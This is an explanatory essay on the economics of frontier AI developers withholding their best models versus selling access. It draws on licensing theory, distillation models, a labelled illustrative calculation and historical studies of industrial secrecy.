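# Can a technology monopolist keep its best systems to itself and stay ahead?

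## The choice between selling a technology and keeping it

A firm that has built a better technology than its rivals can sell it or keep it in-house to make something else, including the next version. A machine-tool maker faces a mild form of this choice, since it could also use the tools it sells to build its next ones. The choice is sharper for developers of artificial intelligence (AI), because a capable AI model can do a growing share of the research that produces its successor.

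Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Each has to decide who may use its models. External deployment means letting people outside the developer use a model, through a product or paid access. Internal deployment means using a model inside the developer, mainly for its own research and engineering. A developer is withholding its most capable model if it doesn't deploy it externally, whether the motive is commercial secrecy, fear of misuse or anything else.

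Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported a debate inside both companies over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Safety concerns drove that debate, but rivals would learn just as little from a withheld model if the reason were commercial.

### Training, serving and the shared computing budget

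A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts the parameters step by step so that its predictions improve. The developer then trains it further through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for passing tests. A training run may take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, and Anthropic warns investors that any given run may fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Serving comes after training, when the finished model computes an answer to each customer request, and every answer uses some chip time.

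A developer uses much the same chips to build new models (research compute) as to answer customers (serving compute), so an hour of chip time used for one is unavailable for the other. Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its share prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and customers want more of it than the company has. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Outsiders seldom see such a split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes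 compute allocation as one of three measures that would let the public follow the pace of development.

If Anthropic had served no customers in those six months, it would have freed at most about a third of its computing budget for research and lost $16.29 billion of revenue, which was well over its whole compute bill.

### The argument in steps

The lead is the time, in months, that the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Spillover is progress that a rival makes because of the leader's work and not its own research. With those two terms, the case that selling undermines itself runs as follows:

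1. Staying ahead costs more each year.
2. Customers pay for it.
3. Customers' access to the model teaches rivals, which is spillover.
4. So a commercial leader wears away its own lead through the same sales that pay for it.

Few people dispute that costs are rising. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* explains that each new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has to be bigger than the last and needs more data and computing power. On Tom's Hardware's figures, the company's compute bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Financial Express reports that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. *unit economics vs the singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if a developer stopped building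 new models and relied on its existing ones, competitors would catch up, undercut it and take its market share.

Anthropic relies mainly on customers to pay for all this, though investors also contribute. Substantially all of its revenue comes from its AI tools. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's compute commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion of capital raised and $131 billion still on hand. That is about a seventh of the commitments. Raising more may also depend on sales. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a startup founder, said that developers need to raise another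 $20 billion every year and must show revenue growth to get it. If that is right, outside capital only postpones the need for customers.

Selling access to a model can help rivals in at least two ways. One is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A rival can do this by sending a large number of requests and saving the answers, without seeing the original's parameters. Rivals can also use the model in their own work. If the best coding model is available to everyone, it speeds up the engineers of competing developers too. But some of the researchers in the study by Field and colleagues doubted that a developer could keep its advantage even if it sold nothing, because employees would still change jobs, spies would still steal, and other teams would still make the same discoveries independently.

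Sales speed up the leader as well as its rivals, so the conclusion that selling shrinks the lead also requires showing that sales help rivals more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of sales pays for research that advances the leader by an extra six months, while spillover from those sales saves the nearest rival four months. The lead then grows by two months. If the numbers were reversed, it would shrink by two months.

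Apart from the risk of copying, a developer has another reason to keep its model to itself. Chips that serve customers aren't available for research, and this matters more as the model gets better at research. One former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that revenue from selling access may eventually seem small compared with what a developer could gain by using its best system internally.

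### The exception for actors with other money

The argument assumes that the leader depends on revenue from its customers. But a state can fund research from taxes, and a company that already dominates another market can fund it from those profits. Google and Meta have advertising businesses, which Anthropic lacks. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) credits Google's parent company with a "cash moat". Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought laboratories inside large technology companies might have more freedom to keep their models internal.

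The argument for keeping a technology is that a monopolist that keeps its best systems to itself could spend as much as its commercial rivals while giving them nothing to copy, so its lead would last or even grow. Stix and colleagues explain why it might grow. If AI systems can take over the work of AI researchers, the developer with the best system improves fastest and is best placed to extend its lead.

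A developer without a rich parent company might also fund itself by using its model to make money directly. *how the ai labs make profit maybe eventually*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a model's intelligence may be worth more inside the company than on sale, because the developer doesn't have to share the value with a customer. The evidence it gives is thin so far: Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs, and rumours that the startup Safe Superintelligence trades on financial markets. One frontier researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought developers instead gain more by trading with people in other fields, because those people know far more about their fields than developers do.

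A monopolist funded by a parent company or a government can afford to keep its best systems to itself, but the funding alone doesn't make that a wise choice. Shareholders may still ask why the parent company isn't selling a product it could sell, and a government has other uses for its tax revenue.

### Five options, from open sale to internal use

A developer can go further than selling access to a model and release it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer then gives up all control over copying. Open-weight models matter to every seller because they give all competitors a minimum level of capability. They trail closed models by only about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI, cited by TechCentral.ie.

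Selling the best model to anyone is the most open commercial option. The developer usually does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model, and charges by usage. This reaches the widest market and earns the most from model access. It also leaves the developer most exposed, since any customer can collect the best model's outputs for distillation or use the model to help build a competing one.

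A developer can instead sell a weaker version. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues expected developers to train a large model, keep it, and distil it into cheaper models for their customers. Rivals can then copy only the cheaper model. The income lasts as long as the weaker version beats what others offer, which requires a long lead. Open models are four months behind, so a version much further behind than that would compete with models customers can download. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Older models therefore earned relatively little when customers could buy a newer Claude, but the figure doesn't show what those customers would have paid without one.

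The next step is to sell finished products but no access to the model behind them. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* describes a developer that uses its best model to build software that competitors cannot match with older technology. The developer profits from selling a coding assistant or a design tool, but it probably loses most of its API revenue, and its former API customers become its competitors. The model becomes harder to copy, though rivals can still buy a coding product and obtain code that the model wrote.

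Big Technology argues that the choice depends on the size of the lead. One or two developers with a long lead should sell access at a high markup, several developers who are nearly tied should compete on products, and a developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep the model for its own products. The reasoning of Stix and colleagues suggests instead that a developer far ahead should sell less. They differ because Big Technology treats the best model as an ingredient of software, while Stix and colleagues treat it mainly as a means of building the next model. Economists have formal methods for working out when the owner should sell in either case.

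Restricted release means deploying a technology only to a short list of vetted customers. A few buyers with valuable uses may pay high prices, and some will find applications that the developer lacks the expertise to find. The developer's total gain is still likely to be much smaller than from open sale. The developer knows who has access and can bind them by contract, so copying through this channel requires a vetted customer to break its contract.

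A developer that deploys a model only internally earns nothing from selling it, but can benefit through faster research or profit from a business it runs with the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the internal uses: AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. The developer also avoids the work of a release. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) says this work includes safety filters, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners, legal work, and extra training in skills that research does not need, such as making slides. He expects the drawbacks of release to grow and the benefits to shrink for a leading developer, widening the gap between internal and public models. A developer that keeps its technology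 internal can still lose it through what employees know and what intruders steal.

Developers can combine these options and move between them over time. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and during that time it is withholding the model. Patel notes that when progress speeds up, the same number of months represents a larger difference in capability. A leader's practical advantage can therefore grow even if its lead in months stays constant.

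### A partly conditional question

A monopolist is the only supplier of a product with no close substitute, and no AI developer fits that description today. Axios reported that OpenAI led in the autumn of 2025, followed by Google and then, by the spring of 2026, Anthropic, with OpenAI closing in again by late April. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) quotes Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, describing "constant leapfrogging" between developers. According to Big Technology, there may be five, six or seven developers near the top.

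These comparisons mostly cover models at release. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can't compare those models, so a developer could have a long lead that public rankings would not show. The question of what a monopolist could do is also partly hypothetical, since it asks what would happen if one developer, or a state, got far ahead of the rest. Developers take that possibility seriously enough to plan around it. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

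Evidence about a monopolist that withholds its best systems has to show both whether withholding stops rivals from catching up and whether the monopolist can keep pace without the sales. The first depends on how much of the rivals' progress comes from the monopolist's sales, and how much from their own research, people they hire and theft. To keep pace, the monopolist would need other funding, the chips no longer used to serve customers, and research done by the model itself to make up for the lost revenue and whatever it would have learned from customers. Even rivals who learn nothing from the monopolist may still overtake it by using revenue from their own customers.

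## What economic theory says about selling or withholding

Economists studied a similar choice in manufacturing long before AI developers faced it. A firm that owns a better production process can keep it to itself, or license it to other firms for a fee and then compete with them. The traditional advice was to keep it, because a licensee takes part of the profit, contracts over know-how are expensive to write, and an extra competitor pushes prices down. Yet many large manufacturers license their technology. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) reports that Texas Instruments earned more than $1.8 billion in royalties between 1986 and 1993, roughly as much as its net income over those years.

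### Licensing a competitor

Arora and Fosfuri explain this with two effects of licensing on the owner's profit. The revenue effect is the part of the licensee's profit that the owner collects in fees, and the rent dissipation effect is the profit the owner loses to the added competition. A monopolist normally loses more than it collects, because competition reduces the industry's total profit and the monopolist bears the whole reduction. Once the market has a second producer, that producer bears part of the reduction, while the licensor still keeps all the fees.

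When N equal firms share a market, each earns a profit of π(N). If the owner can collect the licensee's whole profit, one licence changes the owner's income by 2π(N + 1) − π(N). In a textbook market where firms choose how much to produce, demand is a straight line and production costs nothing, profit per firm is proportional to 1/(N + 1)². If a monopolist would earn $100 million in this market, two firms would earn about $44 million each, three would earn $25 million each and four would earn $16 million each.

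A monopolist that licenses one competitor collects two profits of about $44 million, for a total of $89 million, which is $11 million less than it would earn without licensing. Suppose instead that two firms own equally good technologies, each earns $44 million, and each can license at most one newcomer. If one grants a licence, it collects two profits of $25 million and gains about $6 million, while the other owner drops to $25 million. The other owner then does better by granting a licence too, which leaves both with $32 million instead of $44 million. Neither can improve its position by stopping alone. *Licensing the market for technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 2003), the published version of the paper, keeps the result that each owner may profit from licensing even though all of them together would earn more if nobody did.

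The result holds only if the owner collects most of the licensee's profit. In the two-owner case above, the first licence is profitable only if the fee exceeds about 78% of that profit. The incentive to license also depends on the owner's other business. A research laboratory with no factory licenses most readily because it has no product sales to lose. Arora and Fosfuri show that replacing one of two producers with such a laboratory makes the remaining producer license more as well.

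Fosfuri (2006), in *The Licensing Dilemma*, tested the idea on 153 large chemical firms and 107 products, counting the plants for which each firm licensed its process between 1986 and 1996. Firms licensed about 50% more when there were five other potential suppliers of the technology than when there were none. Licensing peaked at around six other suppliers. On his main estimates, it would fall back to the no-rival rate at about twelve, because suppliers bid down each other's fees and compete for a limited number of licensees. Firms with a larger share of the product market licensed less. He warns that battles to set an industry standard could produce a similar pattern, although he chose mostly mature products, where such battles matter less.

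One of his cases shows how withholding can fail. Union Carbide was the world's largest producer of ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, and kept its process to itself. Scientific Design, an engineering firm that made no ethylene glycol, aggressively licensed a different process, which came to have the largest share of built capacity. Secrecy protected Union Carbide's process, but newcomers bought Scientific Design's instead. Union Carbide later began to license selectively.

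There is also some evidence that licensing weakens a firm's market position. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden* found that firms which licensed valuable technologies had slower growth in market share, and that they asked for stronger payment terms to make up for it. This is a correlation, and licensing may not have caused the slower growth, since firms that expect their position to weaken may be keener to license.

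Fosfuri's argument assumes that every supplier's technology does the job equally well. He allows that a firm whose process is cheaper to run may still refuse to license it when many others are offering inferior ones. Whether the leading AI developer should sell therefore depends both on how many developers there are and on how well the second-best model would serve the customer's purpose.

### Access, copying and the other things an innovator needs

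A firm that licenses a chemical process hands over the process itself, while a developer that sells API access gives customers answers and keeps the parameters on its own servers. *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) uses the term "appropriability regime" for the conditions that decide how much of the profit an innovator can keep, chiefly how easy the technology is to copy and how well the law protects it. Teece's revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example of a tight regime. Its example of a loose one is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure that anyone who has read it can use.

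API access partly resembles his petrochemical example. Many petrochemical processes depend on a catalyst that only the licensor knows how to make. The licensee agrees not to analyse the catalyst, and analysis would reveal little about how to make it. If the licensee breaks the contract, the licensor can stop supplying it. An AI developer can likewise cut off a customer's access, leaving the customer without the model. But this doesn't undo any distillation the customer has already done.

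Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, work out what a rival would do if it could train on an incumbent's output. In their model, the incumbent sells an AI model of fixed quality at a fixed price per token (a small piece of text). A rival that buys n tokens and trains on them gets a model of quality q_max − k/nᵗ, where k and t describe how efficiently it learns and t is between 0 and 1. The ceiling, q_max, is always below the incumbent's quality. If, to use invented values, the incumbent's quality is 10, the ceiling is 9, k = 8 and t = ½, then four units of tokens give the rival a quality of 5, sixteen give 7 and sixty-four give 8, so each further step towards the ceiling costs much more than the last.

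In this model, raising the price of access can increase copying. For one simple distribution of customers' tastes, Sen and colleagues prove that the rival distils more as the incumbent's price rises to a threshold, and less as it rises further. A rival facing a low-priced incumbent can't win on price alone and needs quality, while one facing a high-priced incumbent can sell a mediocre model well enough at a low price. The incumbent can respond by distilling its own model and selling the cheaper copy, which can push the rival out or make copying less attractive. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how cheaply the incumbent can run the copy.

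They compare the distilling rival with one that gets its training data elsewhere. That rival pays more for data or gets worse data, but they assume it can still approach the same ceiling. Withholding therefore makes the rival's progress more expensive but doesn't lower its ceiling, at least under this assumption. The analysis covers only a single incumbent model that never improves, so it shows how distillation changes prices and profits within one generation of models, but not who would lead in the next.

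Even a company whose technology nobody can copy needs other things to sell it, such as factories, distribution, marketing and after-sales service. Teece called these complementary assets. Some are generic, meaning that anyone can rent them. Others are specialised to the innovation, which gives an advantage to whoever already owns them. EMI, a British music and electronics company, invented the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays, and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare could provide both, and they were able to copy the machine's essential features. EMI had lost its market leadership by 1978 and soon left the business.

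EMI would not have done better by keeping the scanner to itself, since it had no patients to scan. Teece recommends that an innovator contract for the assets it needs when its technology is well protected and those assets are easy to find. When copying is easy and a specialised asset is critical, he recommends owning that asset, if the innovator can afford it and competitors are not better placed to get it first. An innovator short of cash may have to settle for a minority stake or a contract. He adds that owning every asset is usually unnecessary and too expensive.

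A developer that wants to profit from its model without selling access needs many assets besides the model. It already has chips and engineers. If it goes into drug discovery, it will also need laboratories and will have to run clinical trials and deal with regulators. If it goes into law, it will need clients who trust it. A parent company that already owns such assets therefore helps both by paying for research and by providing somewhere to use the resulting model.

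### Learning from production and from customers

Selling may also lower the seller's costs through experience. *The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models firms whose unit costs fall as their accumulated output grows. If each doubling of total output cut unit cost by 20%, for example, a product that cost $100 to make after the first thousand units would cost $80 after two thousand, $64 after four thousand and about $51 after eight thousand. A firm that sells early lowers its costs before its rivals do, an advantage it gives up by withholding.

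Spence also considered the case in which one firm's learning spills over to others. If rivals pick up most of what the leader learns from production, its early sales help them too, and its head start is worth less. For AI, the learning curve describes the cost of answering requests better than it describes the discovery of new methods. A developer that runs its models on a large scale for its own research is also producing, so it will learn some of the same lessons about running them cheaply.

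A firm can also learn from its customers. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model competition between firms that improve their products with customer data. They distinguish two kinds of learning. A firm can learn from the pooled data of many customers, which can improve the product for everybody, and it can learn about one customer through repeated use, which makes that customer harder to win away. A firm that withholds its system gets neither kind of learning from outsiders. Its own staff can still report every failure they notice, and they may be the most useful testers available for a model meant to do AI research. But they are poor substitutes for doctors or accountants if the model is meant for hospitals or audits.

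Teece thought contact with the market mattered most before an industry had settled on a standard design, when the inventor's first idea is often wrong. At that stage, an innovator whose product is easy to copy should stay close to its users so that their needs can change the design. De Havilland built the first commercial jet airliner but committed to producing a flawed design, and Boeing's later design won. A developer that withholds its model for a year risks finding out late that it trained it for the wrong tasks.

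However, a seller doesn't always learn from how customers use its product. The forum essay on profiting from internal use cites Cursor, which sells a coding tool that can run on other companies' models. Cursor can record which edits programmers prefer and train its own models on those choices. A developer that sells only API access may therefore earn the fee while its customer learns from the usage. If it sold the finished coding tool, it would earn the revenue and learn from the usage itself.

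*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) weighs an incumbent's learning against the help its openness gives a new entrant. The entrant's cost of reaching quality Q is cQ² divided by (1 + γη₁)(1 + η₂), where c sets the level of cost, η₁ is how much the incumbent has disclosed, γ is how much of that the entrant can reuse, and η₂ is how adaptable the current model is. When η₁ and γ are both 1, disclosure halves the entrant's cost. If the entrant's model is less compatible, with a γ of 0.25, the same disclosure cuts the cost by a fifth, and the incumbent can stay more open without losing its market. The incumbent restricts disclosure when the future business it would protect is worth more than the revenue it gives up now. Disclosure here means public material for adapting models, which is closer to an open-weight release than to selling access, but a developer deciding whether to sell access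 has to make the same comparison.

### Two arguments for keeping the model

Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology in July 2026 that a narrow lead favours keeping the model and selling products. The leaders face competition from Chinese open-weight models and from Google, Meta and SpaceX, which he thinks care less about profit from AI. He reasons that this competition pushes down the price of access, so more of the profit goes to whoever has the best products and whoever owns the computing power to run them. He sees openings across the software industry because established companies are held back by old products and rigid organisations.

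The chemical evidence supports the first part of this. In Fosfuri's data, licensing became less attractive once there were more than about six other suppliers, which is close to Kantrowitz's count of leading AI developers. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since plants for making plastics have little in common with AI models. But in both industries, competition among many sellers erodes the licensing fee.

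The second part is harder to reconcile with the theory. If several developers have nearly equal models, a software company that loses access to one will buy access to another and use it to build a competing product. The first developer then faces the competition it hoped to avoid and also loses the fee. Fosfuri uses this reasoning to explain why owners of equivalent technologies license them. Kantrowitz's advice works only if the leader's model, despite its narrow lead, can be used to build products that the next-best model cannot. This may be true of some products for a few months. To keep the customers for those products after rivals catch up, the developer would need complementary assets, such as a sales force or software that is hard to replace.

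Kantrowitz also thinks that a developer with a long lead should sell access at a high markup. The monopolist in Arora and Fosfuri's model never licenses, because it already supplies the whole product market and every licensee would take sales from it. An AI developer doesn't run hospitals or law firms, so in those industries it resembles the research laboratory that has no product sales to lose. On this reasoning, it should sell access to hospitals but think harder about selling to companies whose coding tools compete with its own. It would still have to consider whether any of its customers might distil the model.

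Kantrowitz concedes that the developer would lose API revenue, which would be awkward for companies preparing to go public. The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed holding back the best models and said of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." The plan pays only if profits from the new products exceed the API profits the developer gives up. That has to happen soon, because the developer loses API customers at once but has to win product customers one at a time. Selling products instead of API access is a milder form of withholding than keeping the model for internal research, because the developer still has paying customers.

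The forum essay extends the argument to companies that use their model themselves, in markets where an advantage is worth most to a single owner. Its main example is financial trading. Suppose a trader finds the same asset priced 1% apart on two exchanges and can make $100 million of trades on it a year. Alone, the trader makes $1 million. If a second trader learns of the difference, competition might narrow it to 0.5%, leaving them $500,000 to split. Selling the discovery therefore destroys part of its value, much as the monopolist's licence reduced the industry's profit from $100 million to $89 million.

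Trading also avoids some of the problem of complementary assets, because a developer can acquire capital and access to exchanges more easily than it can acquire a hospital network. The essay puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, with as much as $50 billion going to a single firm. Anthropic would need about a sixth of the industry's revenue to replace its sales at their rate in the first half of 2026.

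A reader of the essay objected that shopping centre owners rent space to shops rather than run the shops themselves. The author replied that shops have low margins and need skills the owner lacks. He expects developers to use their best models themselves in a few industries with very high margins, and perhaps to sell second-best models to everyone else. This is consistent with Teece and limits the argument to industries where the model is the scarce input. The reader also asked what happens when everyone else has an equally good model within a year. The author thought six months more likely. If so, the developer's lead lasts only as long as it keeps producing better models, and trading profits must come early enough to pay for them.

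### A worked example

The licensing models treat the technologies themselves as given, and so say little about whether a lead lasts. A small calculation can bring research budgets and spillover together. **All the numbers in it are assumptions chosen for illustration.**

Suppose a developer's monthly progress is the square root of its research budget, so quadrupling the budget doubles its speed. Spillover adds directly to the rival's speed. One unit of progress is what a developer with a budget of 1 achieves in a month without spillover. A "six-month lead" means six of these units, which a rival moving faster than one unit per month would cover in less than six calendar months.

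The leader that sells has a budget of 4 and moves at a speed of 2. Its rival has a budget of 1 and spillover of 0.8, so it moves at 1.8. If the leader withholds and has no other funding, its budget falls to 1. Some of its customers go to the rival, whose budget rises to 2.25, but spillover falls to 0.2. A leader with outside funding can withhold and keep its budget of 4. The last column repeats the calculation assuming the rival gains no customers and keeps its budget of 1.

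| Leader | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Change in lead per month | Change if the rival's budget stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access | 2.0 | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Withholds, no other money | 1.0 | 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Withholds, outside funding | 2.0 | 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

A withholder with no other source of money loses a six-month lead in under nine months (6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 8.6). If the rival gains no customers, the same lead lasts thirty months. Withholding would have to make the withholder's research 1.7 times faster to preserve the lead in the first case, and 1.2 times faster in the second.

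Withholding a model helps only by the research speed it adds beyond what selling would allow. A developer that sells its model also uses it internally, so the seller's speed of 2 already includes the model's help to its researchers. Suppose a developer's best model would make its research 2 times as fast if it withheld the model and 1.8 times as fast if it also sold access. Withholding then contributes a factor of 2 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.1, which is too little in either case. It could contribute more if serving customers would take up chips or staff that the research needs. But chips cost money, and a withholder without revenue may be unable to keep paying for them.

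The withholder could instead close the gap with other income. To match a rival moving at 1.7, it needs a budget of 1.7², or 2.89. It has 1 left after losing 3, so new income has to supply 1.89, about 63% of the loss. Kantrowitz's product business would have to bring in that much, and somewhat more if rivals can learn from the products.

In the main case, the funded withholder's lead grows by 0.3 a month, only slightly more than the seller's 0.2. Withholding reduces the spillover the rival receives by 0.6, but the rival also gains customers, which adds 0.5 to what it achieves with its own research. If selling gave the rival spillover of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the seller's lead would grow by 0.5 a month, and even a developer with plenty of outside money would do better to sell. Whether withholding lengthens a funded leader's lead depends on how much spillover it prevents and how much money it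 sends to the rival.

These results also depend on the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of the budget. If speed rose only with the cube root, extra money would buy less, so the seller would lose about 0.2 a month and the funded withholder would gain a little under 0.1, while the unfunded withholder would still lose about 0.5. If speed rose in direct proportion to the budget, the seller would gain 2.2 a month and the funded withholder about 1.6. Withholding therefore looks better when research depends less on money.

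Selling and withholding also lead to different outcomes after the rival catches up. Suppose selling gave away spillover of 1.2, so that the rival moved at 2.2 and slowly closed on the seller. The rival's own research would still advance at only 1 a month. It would stay just behind the seller if Sen and colleagues are right that a distilled model can't beat the original, and if other spillover also depends on having someone ahead to learn from. If a company withholds its systems and has no other source of money, its own research advances at 1 a month while its rival's advances at 1.5. That rival would overtake it and keep pulling away, even with no more spillover.

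## Surveys and natural experiments on industrial secrecy

In the worked example, the rival still gained an assumed 0.2 a month from spillover after the leader stopped selling. Economists have studied how much leaks from firms that try to keep secrets, though in much older industries than AI. Some asked managers how well secrecy works and how soon rivals find out. Others used natural experiments, in which an outside event affects similar cases differently. Here, the event was a US government order to keep an invention secret, which matters because the owners had not chosen secrecy themselves.

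### How managers rate secrecy

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reported what became known as the Yale survey. The survey asked senior research executives in more than one hundred manufacturing industries how well different methods protect the profits from new products and new processes, or ways of making things. Executives rated secrecy as better protection for processes than for products, which makes sense because a buyer can take a product apart while the process stays in the factory. They also rated lead time, the advantage of being first, above patents. The discussion-paper version, *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial R&D* (1988), describes such answers as "informed opinions" rather than quantitative measures.

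The Carnegie Mellon survey followed in 1994. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. In most industries, the laboratories relied most on secrecy and lead time and least on patents. Firms also used secrecy for products much more than they had in the early 1980s, so the gap in its use between products and processes had narrowed. Evans (2013), in *An Introduction to Levin, Klevorick, Nelson, and Winter (1987)*, gives two reasons for the low opinion of patents: rivals can often invent around them, and an application discloses the invention.

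Managers favoured secrecy less in practice than in their survey answers. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that firms patented more than 80% of their patentable inventions in drugs and chemicals, and about 60% even in motor vehicles, where no firm thought patents essential. He concludes that firms generally prefer a patent to a trade secret when they can get one. This is compatible with the survey answers, since a firm can patent a product's design and keep its low-cost production method secret.

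Most of these firms were selling the products they kept secrets about, so their high ratings for secrecy are little evidence for withholding the product itself. An AI developer that sells API access but doesn't publish its training methods is already using the kind of secrecy the executives recommended. The ratings probably also overstate how well secrecy works, because firms choose it for things they expect to be able to hide.

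### How quickly rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic figures on how quickly industrial secrets leaked, drawn from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information on how the new product or process worked within about a year. A firm can use a process for years without selling it to anyone, so declining to sell did not by itself keep these secrets for long.

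One way secrets get out is through conversation. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, explains that engineers often need know-how too specialised for anyone to have published. Working it out alone is slow and expensive, and engineers at competing firms with similar products or processes are the most likely to have it already, so it is tempting to ask them. AI researchers at different companies have the same reason to talk to each other, even when their companies withhold models from customers.

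*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how quickly firms build on each other's work, rather than how quickly they understand it. The most common delay before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures include the time the citing firm needed for its own research, which is one reason they are so much longer than Mansfield's.

In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner measured the cost of imitation more directly. They studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates for the other 14. The cost of imitation covered everything from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's applied research to the day its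 version went on sale.

Mansfield found that imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation on average and took about 70% as long. Both ratios varied widely between products. The cost ratio was below 40% or above 90% for about half of them, and the time ratio was below 40% or above 100% for about half. Patents added a median of only 11% to the cost of imitating the products they covered, and competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

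These averages give a rough idea of how long a lead might last. Suppose a firm takes three years to bring a product to market after deciding to develop it, and an imitator needs 70% of that time, or about 25 months. If the imitator starts when it hears of the decision, 12 to 18 months after it was made, it reaches the market one to seven months after the innovator. If it has to wait until it knows how the finished product works, a year after launch, it arrives about three years after the innovator. The first case is probably too favourable to the imitator, since a rival that has only heard of a project has little to copy. Even so, the length of the lead depends heavily on whether rivals need the details or only need to know that the product is worth attempting.

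For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had a technological edge. This edge was usually know-how gained from developing and producing related products, which patents don't reveal and rivals can't easily acquire, at least for a time. A developer far ahead in AI might resemble these firms more than it resembles the average innovator. For two other products, patenting would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because it would have disclosed essential information that their makers had managed to keep secret.

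All 48 products had gone on sale, so imitators could buy and examine them. Imitating a withheld product would presumably take longer, but Mansfield's figures can't show how much longer.

### Inventions that the government made secret

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 of those filed. Inventors could not disclose or patent their inventions while the orders stood. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders together in November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the applications in government archives, of which 6,353 later became patents. He excluded the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after the war.

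He first looked at what happened to the owners. Every owner in his main sample had patented before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order, so he could compare owners who had many of their wartime applications made secret with owners who had few. This is fairer than comparing them with firms in fields the military ignored. The table gives his estimates, in percentage points, of how the chance of patenting in a field changed from the early 1930s for an owner whose wartime applications in that field were all secret, relative to an owner for whom almost none were secret.

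| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27.0 | −30.4 | −24.5 |
| No wartime research contract | −39.6 | −38.2 | −25.5 |
| Wartime research contract | +11.9 | +8.8 | +2.6 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67.0 | −64.6 | −40.1 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −21.7 | −18.1 | −17.9 |

The estimates for contractors and for large owners are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The two kinds of owner had not diverged measurably before the war, which makes the secrecy orders a more plausible cause. Gross also found that the owners with the highest shares of secret applications account for most of the effect, so a few secrecy orders probably did an owner little harm.

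Gross thinks that many firms moved their research elsewhere, although a fall in patenting could also mean that they kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. If firms had only swapped patents for trade secrets, he would expect large firms to react most, but small firms reacted more.

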